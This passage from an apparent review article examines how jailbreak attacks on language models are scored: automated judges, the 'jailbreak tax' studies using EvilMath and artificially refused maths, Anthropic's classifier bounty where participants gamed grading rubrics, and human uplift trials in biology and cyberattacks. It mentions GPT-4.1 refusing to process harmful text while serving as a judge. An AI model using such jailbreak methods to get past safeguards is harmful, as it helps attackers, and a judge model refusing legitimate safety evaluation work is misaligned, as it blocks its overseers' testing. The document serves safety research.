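A total of 0.25 or less is a failure, 0.75 or more is a full success, and anything in between, such as the 0.55 here, is a partial success. When Chu and colleagues need a yes-or-no result, they count any total above 0.25 as a success.

A weighted sum lets a strong part make up for a missing one, which isn't how most tasks work. If the response had described the dough perfectly but omitted the oven, it would have scored 0.80, a full success, even though the reader would end up with raw dough. The result also depends on the weights the model chose in the first step. Two people checked the sub-questions for 100 prompts and found 98 of the sets appropriate, and the weights reasonable in 96 of those. In one failure, the prompt asked for an explanation of an election result that never happened, and the model wrote a sub-question about whether the response corrected the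 error, so a response would have earned points for not doing what the user wanted.

To validate the whole procedure, three people labelled 400 pairs of questions and responses as failed, partially successful or successful. JADES matched the majority label in 98.5% of cases on the yes-or-no version and 86.3% with three classes. Nearly all the disagreement in the three-class version was about full success. People labelled 117 responses fully successful, and JADES rated 48 of those only partially successful. Chu and colleagues attribute this to stricter marking of small errors and omissions. The 0.75 threshold may also be wrong, since nobody fitted it to the human labels.

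The judge's verdicts can depend heavily on which model it uses. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o in every step except the first, GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdict in about 97% of cases, but GPT-4.1 matched it in only about 61%. GPT-4.1 often refused to process the harmful text, so its own safeguards interfered with testing the safeguards of another model.

Chu and colleagues then used JADES to rescore five earlier attacks. One had a reported success rate of 93% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its rate under JADES was 69%, made up of 55% partial successes and 14% full ones.

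### Removing the padding before judging

Responses to jailbreaks often contain material left over from the jailbreak, such as role-play dialogue, repeated instructions or invented characters, which can mislead a judge. JADES removes this material in a single pass, while JailMeter, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues built, refines its selection repeatedly.

It first divides the response into short units of meaning and extracts those that bear on the original question. One model then scores how well the extract answers the question, r, and another scores how free the extract is of superfluous material, k, both from 0 to 1. The program combines these as

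quality = r − β × (1 − k)

where β sets the penalty for padding. Suppose β is 0.5 and the response is a story about a baker with a recipe hidden in it. The first extract contains the recipe and half of the dialogue, with r = 0.9 and k = 0.6, so its quality is 0.70. A second extract without the dialogue has k = 0.9 and a quality of 0.85. A third attempt cuts too much and loses the baking time, so r falls to 0.7, k rises to 1 and the quality is 0.70. Since the quality has dropped, the program goes back to the second extract and passes it to a final judge. That judge decides, yes or no, whether the extract understands the question and answers it completely.

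JailMeter classified 97.27% of the 330 labelled responses correctly. A judge that always answered "no" would have been right 77.9% of the time, because only 73 of the responses were complete answers. JailMeter's figures imply that it found 69 of those 73 and wrongly accepted five other responses.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The final judge reached 87.88% without extraction, 90.91% with a single round of extraction, and 97.27% with the full procedure. These scores correspond to 40, 30 and 9 mistakes, so the repeated refinement seems to matter, at least on this set.

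JailMeter gives no credit for a partial answer and doesn't check facts. In attacks spread over several turns, the researchers labelled only the model's final response, so help the model gave piecemeal in earlier turns would not count. They also warn that an attacker could write text to mislead the judge.

### Convincing answers and correct answers

Suppose a model responds to the sourdough request with exact weights, clear steps and a confident tone, but calls for ten times too much salt. The recipe is specific, and it would convince anyone who doesn't bake, but the bread would be inedible. What a reader knows affects whether an answer convinces them but not whether it is correct, which depends on what happens when someone follows it.

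Some responses should be judged by how convincing they are. A fake news story or a fraudulent email has no correct version, and the person who asked for it mainly needs other people to believe it. Requests like these make up a good part of the StrongREJECT prompts. Instructions, though, may be worthless if they contain a mistake, even if they sound confident.

Souly and colleagues' guidelines required human raters to check factual claims with a search engine and deduct points for errors. The automated judge had no search engine. Its rubric tells it to mention errors in its analysis, but the two ratings that enter the score are for how specific and how convincing the response is. The judge's scores closely matched the human ratings overall, but this doesn't establish that it can recognise errors, because most of the responses in the test were worthless for more obvious reasons and the raters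 may have missed some errors too.

Chu and colleagues added an optional fact-checking step to JADES. A model splits the response into individual claims, checks each against Wikipedia and marks it right, wrong or unknown, and the judge lowers the score for wrong claims. They tested this on 200 responses to 50 questions with definite answers. With fact-checking, JADES put 97% of the responses in the right one of its three classes, up from 85% without it. The test favoured the fact-checker because the reference answers also came from Wikipedia, which is unlikely to answer an attacker's most dangerous questions. Since 72% of the responses were failures, a judge that labelled every response a failure would have been right 72% of the time.

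Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, instead give the judge a reference answer for comparison. Their method, FJAR, puts each response through a series of checks and stops at the first one it fails:

1. If the response refuses, it is "rejective".
2. If it doesn't deal with the topic, which the judge checks against a list of keywords, it is "irrelevant".
3. If it lacks the detail in the reference answer, it is "unhelpful".
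4. If it conflicts with the reference, couldn't work in practice or contains serious errors, it is "incorrect".
5. If it passes every check, it is "successful".

These classes avoid the problem with a multiplied score, because a developer can see whether an attack failed through refusal, lack of detail or error. Lack of detail was the most common cause of failure in the tests, and responses classed as "incorrect" were generally rare.

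The weak point is the quality of the reference, which language models write by answering less harmful parts of the request separately and combining the results. In the experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, supplied this knowledge, and no step checks the reference against an outside source. The judge may therefore accept a response that repeats an error in the reference, or reject a correct answer that uses a different method.

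Even so, the reference made a large difference. Liu and colleagues tested five attacks on four models, with 200 prompts each, and had five graduate students label the results. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the students judged 11.1% of the attacks successful. The average was 9.7% when FJAR judged the responses with the reference, 18.5% when it judged them without it, and 70.0% with phrase matching. These figures only compare totals. A judge could count the right number of successes but pick the wrong responses, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often FJAR and the students agreed on individual responses.

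### Why each judge does best in its own test

The five methods differ most on answers that are incomplete or wrong. Going by their written rules, they would probably treat three imaginary bread recipes like this:

| Answer | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | JADES | JailMeter | FJAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mix everything, let it rise, then bake" | Zero or low score | Failure | Failure | Failure | Unhelpful |
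| Full recipe with ten times too much salt | High score, unless the judge notices | Success | Full success, unless the judge or the fact-check catches it | Success | Incorrect, if the reference gives the amount |
| Perfect instructions for the dough, nothing about the oven | Fairly high score | Probably a success | Full success (0.80 with the weights above) | Failure | Probably unhelpful |

Such differences help to explain why, in each of the five studies, the researchers' own judge agreed best with the human labels, while judges that had done well elsewhere often did badly. The HarmBench classifier had almost no bias in the test by Souly and colleagues, but in the one by Liu and colleagues it gave an average success rate of 35.9%, more than three times the human figure.

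StrongREJECT's results vary even more. Chu and colleagues found that it caught every success in their set but also accepted many failures. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that it caught only about a quarter of the successes in theirs. The two groups used different versions of the judge, which may explain some of the difference. Chu and colleagues also counted partial answers as successes, while Huang, Zhang and colleagues counted only complete ones. Human labels depend on what the people who wrote the labelling instructions decided "useful" means, so they aren't a neutral standard. A figure such as 97% or 98.5% is best read as evidence that a judge can apply its designers' definition to responses like the ones they collected.

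The human labels in all five studies also cover only responses from models dating from 2024 or earlier, several of them small. Weak models tend to fail in obvious ways, such as giving vague steps or off-topic text. If newer models fail less often but make subtler mistakes, the judges would have to grade more of the cases that were rarest in these tests.

None of the methods accounts for who is asking. A trained baker could use the recipe even without oven instructions, and a beginner could get them by asking a second question. JailMeter would score the recipe as a failure in both cases.

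## The view that answers must be compared with the same model without safeguards

A usefulness score of 0.4 doesn't by itself show how much of the target model's ability a jailbreak gave the attacker. If the same model without safeguards would also have scored 0.4, the attacker got everything the model could provide. If it would have scored 0.9, the attacker got less than half of that, most likely because the jailbreak itself made the answer worse.

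A jailbroken model may answer poorly because it lacks the ability to do better or because the jailbreak degrades its answers. If ability is the limit, the same jailbreak would probably get more from a better model. If the jailbreak is the limit, an attacker could get better answers from the same model by finding a way past the safeguard that degrades its answers less. Some researchers therefore compare each answer with what the same model, or a close substitute, produces without safeguards.

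In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether a jailbreak restores the model's original abilities from whether those abilities are useful for the harmful purpose. A single usefulness score combines these two questions. Only the second requires a judgment about harm, so researchers can study the first with harmless questions that have known answers and that the model has some reason to refuse.

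### Experiments in which the model has no reason to refuse

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks damage a model's abilities, because many jailbreaks that got past refusal training produced worthless answers. Refusal training itself could also make a model's answers worse, so they ran two experiments in which that training should have no effect.

The first experiment in "A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" used Dolphin, a model without safeguards. The researchers altered all 313 of their forbidden prompts with each of 37 jailbreaks and gave the results to Dolphin. Dolphin answers such prompts anyway, so a jailbreak can't make it more willing. If its average StrongREJECT score is lower under one jailbreak than under another, the difference should come from how the jailbreaks affect its ability to understand and answer requests.

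For the second, Souly and colleagues used a model with its safeguards in place and asked it harmless questions. They picked 171 questions at random from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of language models that covers 57 subjects. They altered the questions with jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o, which has no reason to refuse an ordinary exam question. The questions also have an answer key, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

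Souly and colleagues then compared these scores with how often each jailbreak got past the safeguards of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at avoiding refusals tended to produce the lowest scores. They concluded that jailbreaks generally make responses worse, for example less coherent, less factual or less detailed. The damage seemed most obvious with unusual encodings, which makes sense because a model that must first decode a question can make mistakes before it starts to answer.

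The two experiments support each other because they have different weaknesses. The Dolphin experiment used real forbidden prompts but relied on an automated judge, while the GPT-4o experiment had an answer key but no harmful requests.

However, part of the pattern may come from how Souly and colleagues measured willingness. They checked responses for refusal phrases, so a jailbreak that reduced a guarded model to gibberish would have ranked near the top for willingness but done badly on a test of ability. The experiments are therefore good evidence that some jailbreaks damage answers, but weaker evidence that getting past a safeguard in itself makes answers worse. In the same study, automated rewording and persuasion got useful answers from guarded models.

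Willingness also may not have stayed constant. GPT-4o might refuse a harmless geography question placed inside a suspicious role-play, and that would look like a loss of ability. A separate problem is that Dolphin is weaker than GPT-4o, so a stronger model might easily read an encoding that Dolphin can't.

### Teaching a model to refuse harmless questions

The jailbreak had no refusal to overcome in either of these experiments. Nikolić and colleagues found a way to include one while keeping the answer key and the baseline. Outsiders usually can't remove the safeguards from a commercial model, but they can add a safeguard to a model that doesn't have one. A model that answers maths questions has no safeguard against them, so if researchers make it refuse maths, they can use the original model as the baseline.

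There were three sets of questions. The first was 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity from WMDP, a proxy test for knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. The second was 1,000 school maths word problems from GSM8K, and the third was competition maths problems from MATH, which have five levels of difficulty. The biology questions mainly test what a model remembers, and the maths questions test whether it can reason.

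To create the refusals, they used three methods:

- They wrote a system prompt that told the model not to answer questions on the subject. The jailbreaks could not alter this instruction, although one of them added a contrary instruction after it.
- They trained the model further on questions about the subject, each paired with a refusal. This took 9,998 examples for biology and 8,790 for maths, and it resembles the way developers train models to refuse harmful requests.
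- They reworded maths problems so that they sounded harmful, and let the model's existing safety training do the refusing.

The system prompt made Llama 3.1 70B refuse 99.6% of the school maths problems, but the much larger 405B version answered more than a fifth of them. Further training brought the refusal rate to about 95% for both the 8B and 70B versions.

This comparison would be meaningless if teaching a model to refuse maths also made it worse at maths, because no jailbreak could recover an ability the model no longer had. Researchers call a loss of ability from safety training an alignment tax. To check for it, Nikolić and colleagues first tested the altered models on subjects the models had not been taught to refuse. A small Llama model scored 83.6% on questions in the humanities and social sciences before the change, 84.6% after training to refuse maths, and 84.1% with a system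 prompt that forbade maths. They also tried jailbreaks that directly reversed the change, such as adding an instruction to answer after all. That instruction restored the 70B model's full accuracy in both subjects, so the system prompt had done no lasting damage.

The evidence is slightly weaker for the models that learned to refuse through training. Further training on questions with proper answers largely restored their accuracy, but that training could also have repaired some damage.

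### EvilMath and UnicornMath

A model that refuses maths because of a system prompt has an artificial safeguard. To test a real one, Nikolić and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the school problems to mention bombs, drug trafficking and similar subjects, without changing the numbers or the logic. In their simplest example, "1 + 1" becomes one bomb plus one bomb. If the target model still answered a reworded problem, GPT-4o reworded it again with another subject, up to five times. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, refused 92.8% of the resulting set, called EvilMath, although the answers were only numbers.

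The rewording could make a problem harder even if the model doesn't refuse it. GPT-4o might omit a necessary fact, or the strange story might cause the target model to make mistakes. The researchers therefore made a second version of the problems, called UnicornMath, with harmless but equally odd subjects such as unicorns, magic potions and rare gemstones. They kept an EvilMath problem only if the target model had correctly answered the UnicornMath version, and they used the model's performance on UnicornMath as the baseline.

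Llama 3.1 405B answered 95.1% of the original school problems correctly, but only 52.0% of the UnicornMath versions. Without this control, a tester might have blamed the jailbreaks for a drop in accuracy that the rewording caused.

Keeping only the problems a model has already solved makes the baseline look a little too good, because the model may fail some of them by chance on the next attempt. The published baseline for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 56.5%, is odd. It should be close to 100% if the researchers kept only problems the model had solved, unless they measured it before discarding the others.

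One pair of problems shows a model losing an ability when jailbroken. In the harmless version, the model had to work out how much more one worker would earn than another after 20 shipments of cargo, with several raises and payment in kilograms. It correctly answered 20 kilograms. The model refused the harmful version, which involved contraband. Nikolić and colleagues then used a jailbreak that places 100 answered questions before the request. The model gave a detailed explanation, but it divided the shipments wrongly between the pay rates and arrived at 7 kilograms. A judge looking for specific and convincing answers might well have given this answer a high score.

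### How the tax is calculated

For each question p with correct answer y, let A(f, p) be the response that a jailbreak A gets from the guarded model f. If the response is a refusal, A(f, p) = ⊥. Let f₀ be the original model, before anyone taught it to refuse. Nikolić and colleagues define four quantities:

JailSucc = Pr[A(f, p) ≠ ⊥]

JailUtil = Pr[A(f, p) = y | A(f, p) ≠ ⊥]

BaseUtil = Pr[f₀(p) = y]

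JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

JailSucc is the share of questions that the jailbreak gets the model to answer. JailUtil is the share of those answers that are correct, and BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy on all the questions. JTax, the jailbreak tax, is the fraction of BaseUtil that is lost. In one passage, Nikolić and colleagues describe a successful jailbreak as one that gets a correct answer, but JailUtil would then always be 100%, so the formulas are more reliable than that description.

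Suppose the original model solves 900 of 1,000 maths problems, and two jailbreaks give these results once it has learned to refuse maths:

| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems answered | 950 | 200 |
| Correct answers | 190 | 170 |
| JailSucc | 95% | 20% |
| JailUtil | 20% | 85% |
| JTax | (0.90 − 0.20) / 0.90 = 78% | (0.90 − 0.85) / 0.90 = 6% |

A has a far higher evasion rate, but the two jailbreaks produce nearly the same number of correct answers, and B would be more useful to most attackers. Only 30 of B's 200 answers are wrong, so an attacker can mostly rely on them and try another method on the problems that the model refused. Four in five of A's answers are wrong, and a person who needed help with the problems may be unable to tell which.

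The table also shows why JailUtil leaves out refusals. If refusals counted as wrong answers, B would seem to have badly damaged the model's abilities, when it mostly failed to get past the safeguard. However, leaving them out means that JailUtil and BaseUtil can cover different questions, since a jailbreak may work mainly on easy or hard ones.

All three factors matter to an attacker who makes one attempt per question. The share of questions that such an attacker gets answered correctly is

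JailSucc × BaseUtil × (1 − JTax)

which gives 19% for A and 17% for B. A low tax is therefore not enough to make a jailbreak dangerous. If a model solves only 10% of the problems in the first place, a jailbreak with no tax at all still gives the attacker at most 10%.

Jailbreak taxes measured on different kinds of test aren't directly comparable either. The biology questions have four options, so a model that has lost all its knowledge can still get about 25% right by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B's baseline accuracy on these questions was 79.2%, so a jailbreak that left it guessing would have a tax of (79.2 − 25)/79.2, or about 68%. On the maths problems, where the model has to write a number, the tax could approach 100%.

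### How much the jailbreaks cost

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight kinds of jailbreak and reported losses in accuracy ranging from almost nothing to 92%. In the first set of experiments, where a system prompt told Llama 3.1 70B to refuse, an automated rewording attack reduced accuracy on the school maths problems by 91% relative to the original model, from 93.9% to about 8%. Placing many examples before the request reduced accuracy very little in either subject, as did the two jailbreaks that directly reversed the safeguard.

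Some of the loss from rewording may occur because the model that rewrites the prompt changes the problem, not because the answering model becomes less able. The researchers anticipated this and, in one version of the attack, told the rewording model to alter only the text around the question. A related attack, which explores several rewordings at once, always included a similar instruction and still caused some of the largest drops in accuracy on school maths. But a model may not follow such an instruction perfectly, and the tax doesn't distinguish between a model that has become worse at maths and one that is solving a different problem. An attacker gets a wrong answer in both cases, although a careful attacker could notice a missing number and put it back.

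A jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of its tax. With the 70B model, attacks that succeeded about equally often could have very different taxes. The example-based attack got past the system prompt on fewer than 20% of the biology questions, yet it was one of the few that left the model's accuracy largely intact. With the 405B model on the biology questions, the most successful attacks tended to have slightly higher taxes. A developer who ranked these attacks by success rate alone could easily overlook the one that gives the best answers.

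The researchers also thought a more capable model might cope better with an awkward prompt, so they repeated the experiment with the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. They found similarly high jailbreak taxes for most attacks. However, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found smaller losses in more capable Claude models.

The tax did not consistently rise with difficulty. On the hardest competition problems, the 70B model lost more than 80% of its accuracy under one rewording attack and more than 40% under translation, but the tax from both rewording attacks was highest on the school problems. The original model solved only 44.5% of the hardest problems, so an 80% tax there means a fall of about 36 percentage points, while the 91% tax on school maths means about 85.

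The losses on EvilMath were smaller. Both rewording attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the problems, and the largest drop in accuracy for any attack was 26%. The model, the problems and the way of choosing them were all different, and any of these could explain the gap, so the result doesn't show that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less against real safety training than against an artificial refusal. It does show that the loss of accuracy is not only a by-product of artificial refusals.

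### Grading against a helpful-only model's answers

Developers can make the comparison with real forbidden questions because they have helpful-only models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did so in *Constitutional Classifiers*, when they tested input and output classifiers at Anthropic that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to try to defeat the classifiers, and an estimated 183 of those invited actively took part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to ten forbidden questions.

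They were looking for what they call a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject and in effect turns a guarded model into an unguarded one. To recognise one, they needed to know what the unguarded model would have written. They built a rubric for each question in the following way:

1. They gave the plain question to a helpful-only model and collected five answers.
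2. For each answer, a language model listed the key phrases, grouped by topic. It left out words from the question, general knowledge and safety advice.
3. A language model combined the five lists into one rubric, keeping the topics that most of the answers shared. Each topic is worth one point, however many of its phrases appear.
4. The researchers scored the helpful-only answers against the combined rubric, to find the average number of topics they covered, α.
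5. A language model scored each jailbroken answer against the same rubric, after another had turned any coded text into plain English.

For a question about sourdough, the rubric might have 12 topics, such as the ratio of flour to water, the rising time and the oven temperature. Helpful-only answers typically cover about two-thirds of a rubric, so α would be 8. In the public test, an answer succeeded if it covered at least half of α, rounded up, or four topics here. In a later automated test, the researchers lowered the threshold to a quarter of α, with a minimum of two topics, but also had another language model confirm that the response answered the original question. An answer that covered three topics would fail the public test but could pass the automated one.

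The participants submitted 113 reports. None reached the halfway threshold on all ten questions, though nine reached it on more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions. No participant met this standard on more than six questions, even when their best answers from all their reports were combined.

These scores probably overstate how much help the participants got. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded the question until it looked innocent, and others asked for very long answers, which earned points for length. Many of these answers digressed, and the researchers believe that many high-scoring outputs were much less helpful than those of the helpful-only model.

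The rubric makes this possible because an answer can gain points but can't lose them. A sourdough recipe could name the right flour, rising time and temperature, and earn all three points even if it put the steps in an impossible order. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) later inserted mistakes into responses deliberately and found that rubrics of this kind caught only 10.5% of them. The rubric also inherits the helpful-only model's errors. If most of the five answers give the same wrong temperature, that temperature earns a point and the correct one may not.

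### What an unguarded model adds to a success rate

The most revealing use of the helpful-only model came when Sharma and colleagues gave it the participants' own prompts. They took a random 10% of the prompts, ran them on several versions of the system and graded the responses at the halfway threshold:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
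| The same, with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The helpful-only model doesn't refuse, yet it gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only about one prompt in six. Sharma and colleagues think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Most of these prompts would not have gotten the forbidden information from any model, even one without safeguards.

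The model without refusal training gave a successful answer about 16% of the time, compared with 14% for the model with it. Refusal training therefore removed only about an eighth of the possible successes, although the 14% rate alone might suggest that it stops 86% of attacks. The two classifiers together removed about 97% of the possible successes. Readers could not work out these reductions from the guarded models' results alone.

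In the later automated test, the researchers first tried the altered prompts on an unguarded, helpful-only model. They discarded every prompt that failed to draw a harmful answer and tested the guarded systems on the rest. The attack success rate was 86% for a Claude model with refusal training alone and less than 5% once the researchers added classifiers. The second test also used a newer model, different questions and a lower threshold, but much of the rise from 14% to 86% probably comes from leaving out prompts that could never have worked, so it doesn't mean that refusal training had become worse.

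The researchers also used the comparison when building the classifiers. They used a language model to generate attacks as training examples, and found that many of the resulting answers were largely unrelated to the original question. Training on these attacks made the classifiers perform worse. They therefore had a language model compare each answer with one from a helpful-only model, and kept the attack only if the two answers shared enough information.

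A helpful-only model is not quite the same model without safeguards. Its separate training may change how much detail it gives or how confidently it writes, so some of the gap between its answers and those of a jailbroken model could come from style. Researchers avoid this problem when they use a system prompt to make a model refuse maths, because the guarded and unguarded versions then differ only in that instruction.

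### Whether refusing maths can stand in for refusing harm

The main objection to the jailbreak tax study is that it used harmless school maths problems, so its results may not carry over to harmful requests. A single wrong number ruins a maths answer, but responses to many harmful requests can contain mistakes and still be useful. A model that has trouble with the wording of a jailbreak might fail most of its maths problems and still write an effective threatening letter. The maths results could therefore exaggerate the loss of quality for some kinds of harm. They could also understate it if a model with real safety training stays cautious after a jailbreak and leaves out the most important details, which it has little opportunity to do in a maths problem.

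Nikolić and colleagues reply that open-ended harmful questions have no answer key, and that a judge may lack the expertise to grade the answers. Only tasks with checkable answers allow rigorous measurement, and most such tasks are harmless.

I'd put it this way in terms of the experiments: each one gives up something that another one has.

| Experiment | Harmful requests | Refusal to overcome | Answer key |
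|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden prompts given to Dolphin | Yes | No | No |
| Exam questions given to GPT-4o | No | No | Yes |
| Llama models that refuse biology or maths | No | Yes, but artificial | Yes |
| EvilMath given to Claude 3.5 Haiku | In wording only | Yes | Yes |
| Rubrics from a helpful-only model | Yes | Yes | No |

The reply justifies the choice of method, but it doesn't establish that the results transfer to harmful requests. Other experiments offer some support. Dolphin's answers to genuine forbidden prompts also got worse under many jailbreaks, and EvilMath showed a loss with a developer's own safety training. It is therefore reasonable to believe that jailbreaks can make harmful answers worse, and that some do so much more than others. But a 91% jailbreak tax on school maths is not an estimate of how much worse answers to dangerous requests would get. In newer work, Zhu and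 colleagues also used harmless biology questions, and they acknowledge that they assume the losses carry over.

A direct test would need tasks that are both harmful and checkable. Nikolić and colleagues suggest cybersecurity tasks, because a program can often check whether an attack worked. They also ask developers to give researchers access to versions of their models without safeguards. Anthropic already has both parts of this test. It keeps helpful-only models, and its jailbreak test for Fable 5.1 used a program to check whether the attacker had reached its goal.

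## The view that only real help to a person counts

On the fourth view, an answer matters only if a person gets further with it than without it. Instructions do no harm until somebody acts on them, so the quality of an answer is only a proxy, and grading a jailbroken answer against an unguarded one still only compares two texts.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should worry less about whether a model ever produces dangerous text and more about whether it increases the harm people can do. People who take part in safety tests today mostly rate responses and rarely try to carry out a task with the model's help.

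The quality of a response can overstate or understate how much it helps a person. A beginner may ruin a loaf even with a flawless recipe, because it is hard to learn how dough should feel by reading. A mediocre answer may give a skilled baker the one fact they were missing.

### Uplift as a difference between two conditions

The simplest way to write uplift, a person's gain over other available means, is

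uplift = average result with the model − average result without it

Researchers might measure the share of people who succeed at a task, their accuracy or the time they need. One person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without the model, so researchers usually assign people to two groups at random and compare the averages.

Suppose 200 beginners try to bake a sourdough loaf. Half have only a search engine, and the other half also have a jailbroken model that gives them a perfect recipe. Searching turns up an equally good recipe, and 70 people in each group succeed. A judge could reasonably give the model's answer the top usefulness score, but the uplift is 70% − 70% = 0.

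Now suppose the task is to find out why a particular oven leaves the loaf raw in the middle. The model's answer is vague and scores 0.5, but a search turns up nothing, and the answer raises the success rate from 20% to 35%. That is 15 percentage points of uplift, compared with none from the perfect answer in the earlier example. Uplift can also be negative, for example if the model confidently recommends too much salt and people believe it. A usefulness score cannot show this because its minimum is zero.

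An hour of searching would answer StrongREJECT's prompts, so a top score shows that the safeguard failed and the answer was good, but not that the user gained anything more than perhaps some saved time.

### When the information is available elsewhere

Finding public information and telling the right page from the wrong one take skill, so a jailbreak can still help someone even if everything in the answer is already public.

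Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this with 57 biology novices who worked on hard problems at a computer, either with several language models or with the internet alone. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without the models and over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. The researchers' headline figure of 4.16 is larger because it is a ratio of odds, p/(1 − p). Novices without a model got little of what the internet contained, whatever that was, into their answers.

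One of the eight sets of tasks was an exception. For this set, the researchers gave every participant the published paper it was based on, and the groups scored about the same, 0.534 with models and 0.582 without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the need to find the right source, which is where a model would have helped most. The evidence is weak, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But the result fits the argument from availability, because the models seem to have added least where people already had the information.

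The size of the uplift also depends on which alternatives the jailbreak is compared with. If an attacker can download an unguarded model of similar ability, jailbreaking a commercial product adds very little, even if it adds a great deal compared with using a search engine.

### A framework for measuring harmful uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift with a ratio instead of a difference:

U = HAI / H

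U is HAI divided by H, where H is how well people perform alone and HAI is how well they perform with the AI system. U = 1 means no gain, and U = 5 means that people do five times as well. The ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show the starting point. A rise from 1% to 5% and one from 10% to 50% both give U = 5, although the first adds 4 successes per hundred people and the second adds 40.

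They ask for at least three conditions:

1. People work alone, with the tools they would normally have, such as a search engine.
2. The AI system does the task alone.
3. People work with the AI system, through an interface like the one they would really use.

Calculating U requires only the first and third of these. Testing the system alone shows whether the person contributed anything, and Vaccaro and colleagues measure this with a second ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI). On one of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, novices scored 0.104 alone and 0.413 with models, while the models alone averaged 0.411. That gives U ≈ 4.0 and S ≈ 1.0, so the novices did about four times as well with the models as without them, but no better than the models alone. On another test, the models scored 0.605 alone and the novices who used them scored only 0.422, so grading the models' own answers would have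 overstated what those novices could get out of them.

If nobody succeeds without the system, H is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the system has given people an ability they didn't have. With small groups, this could easily be a false alarm, because one success among ten people with the system and none among ten without it is enough to trigger it.

They also claim that the ratio makes results comparable across studies with different measures, which is doubtful. If the average rating of people's work rises from 2 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, U is 2. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the same average rises from 0.25 to 0.75, so U is 3.

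Their criticism of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, applies to most jailbreak research. These exercises end as soon as harmful text appears, so nobody learns whether a user could act on it. The reports also rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools. A rubric built from a helpful-only model's answers doesn't supply that baseline.

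Vaccaro and colleagues think that missing a dangerous uplift is worse than raising a false alarm, which is the error most behavioural researchers try to avoid. They therefore want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, for example U = 5. They also warn against reading "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. Researchers who want to claim that a model is safe should test whether its effect lies within limits they set in advance.

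### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked without guidance on five tasks that stand in for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each person was in.

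The models ran without safety classifiers, so the participants faced fewer obstacles than ordinary customers, but the models may still have had their refusal training.

Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence. Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed it. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, and the ratio U is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that two more successes in the model group would have raised U to about 1.2.

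The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and the trial was too small for the rates they observed. They calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

They therefore pooled the data from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This is compatible with a drop of about a quarter, no effect, or more than a doubling. A fivefold uplift looks unlikely, at least for novices using these models on these tasks.

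There were some signs that the model helped with parts of the work. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the others completed the step. On one task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the model group finished about six days sooner. These differences would not have shown up if the researchers had recorded only whether people finished the whole sequence.

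The participants may not have gotten all the help the models could give. Two in five of those with access never uploaded an image, and the people who used the models most did no better on the one task where the researchers checked this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The models' advice was also often wrong. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, recalls answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts with colleagues and found frequent incorrect advice. They conclude that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

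This complicates the case for the fourth view. If people failed because they couldn't carry out good instructions, only a trial could have revealed it. But if the instructions were wrong, a competent grader could have predicted much of the result by reading the answers.

### Trials with safeguards in place

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them with AI tools, attempted three simulated cyberattacks. The estimated uplift from AI in completing an attack was generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI.

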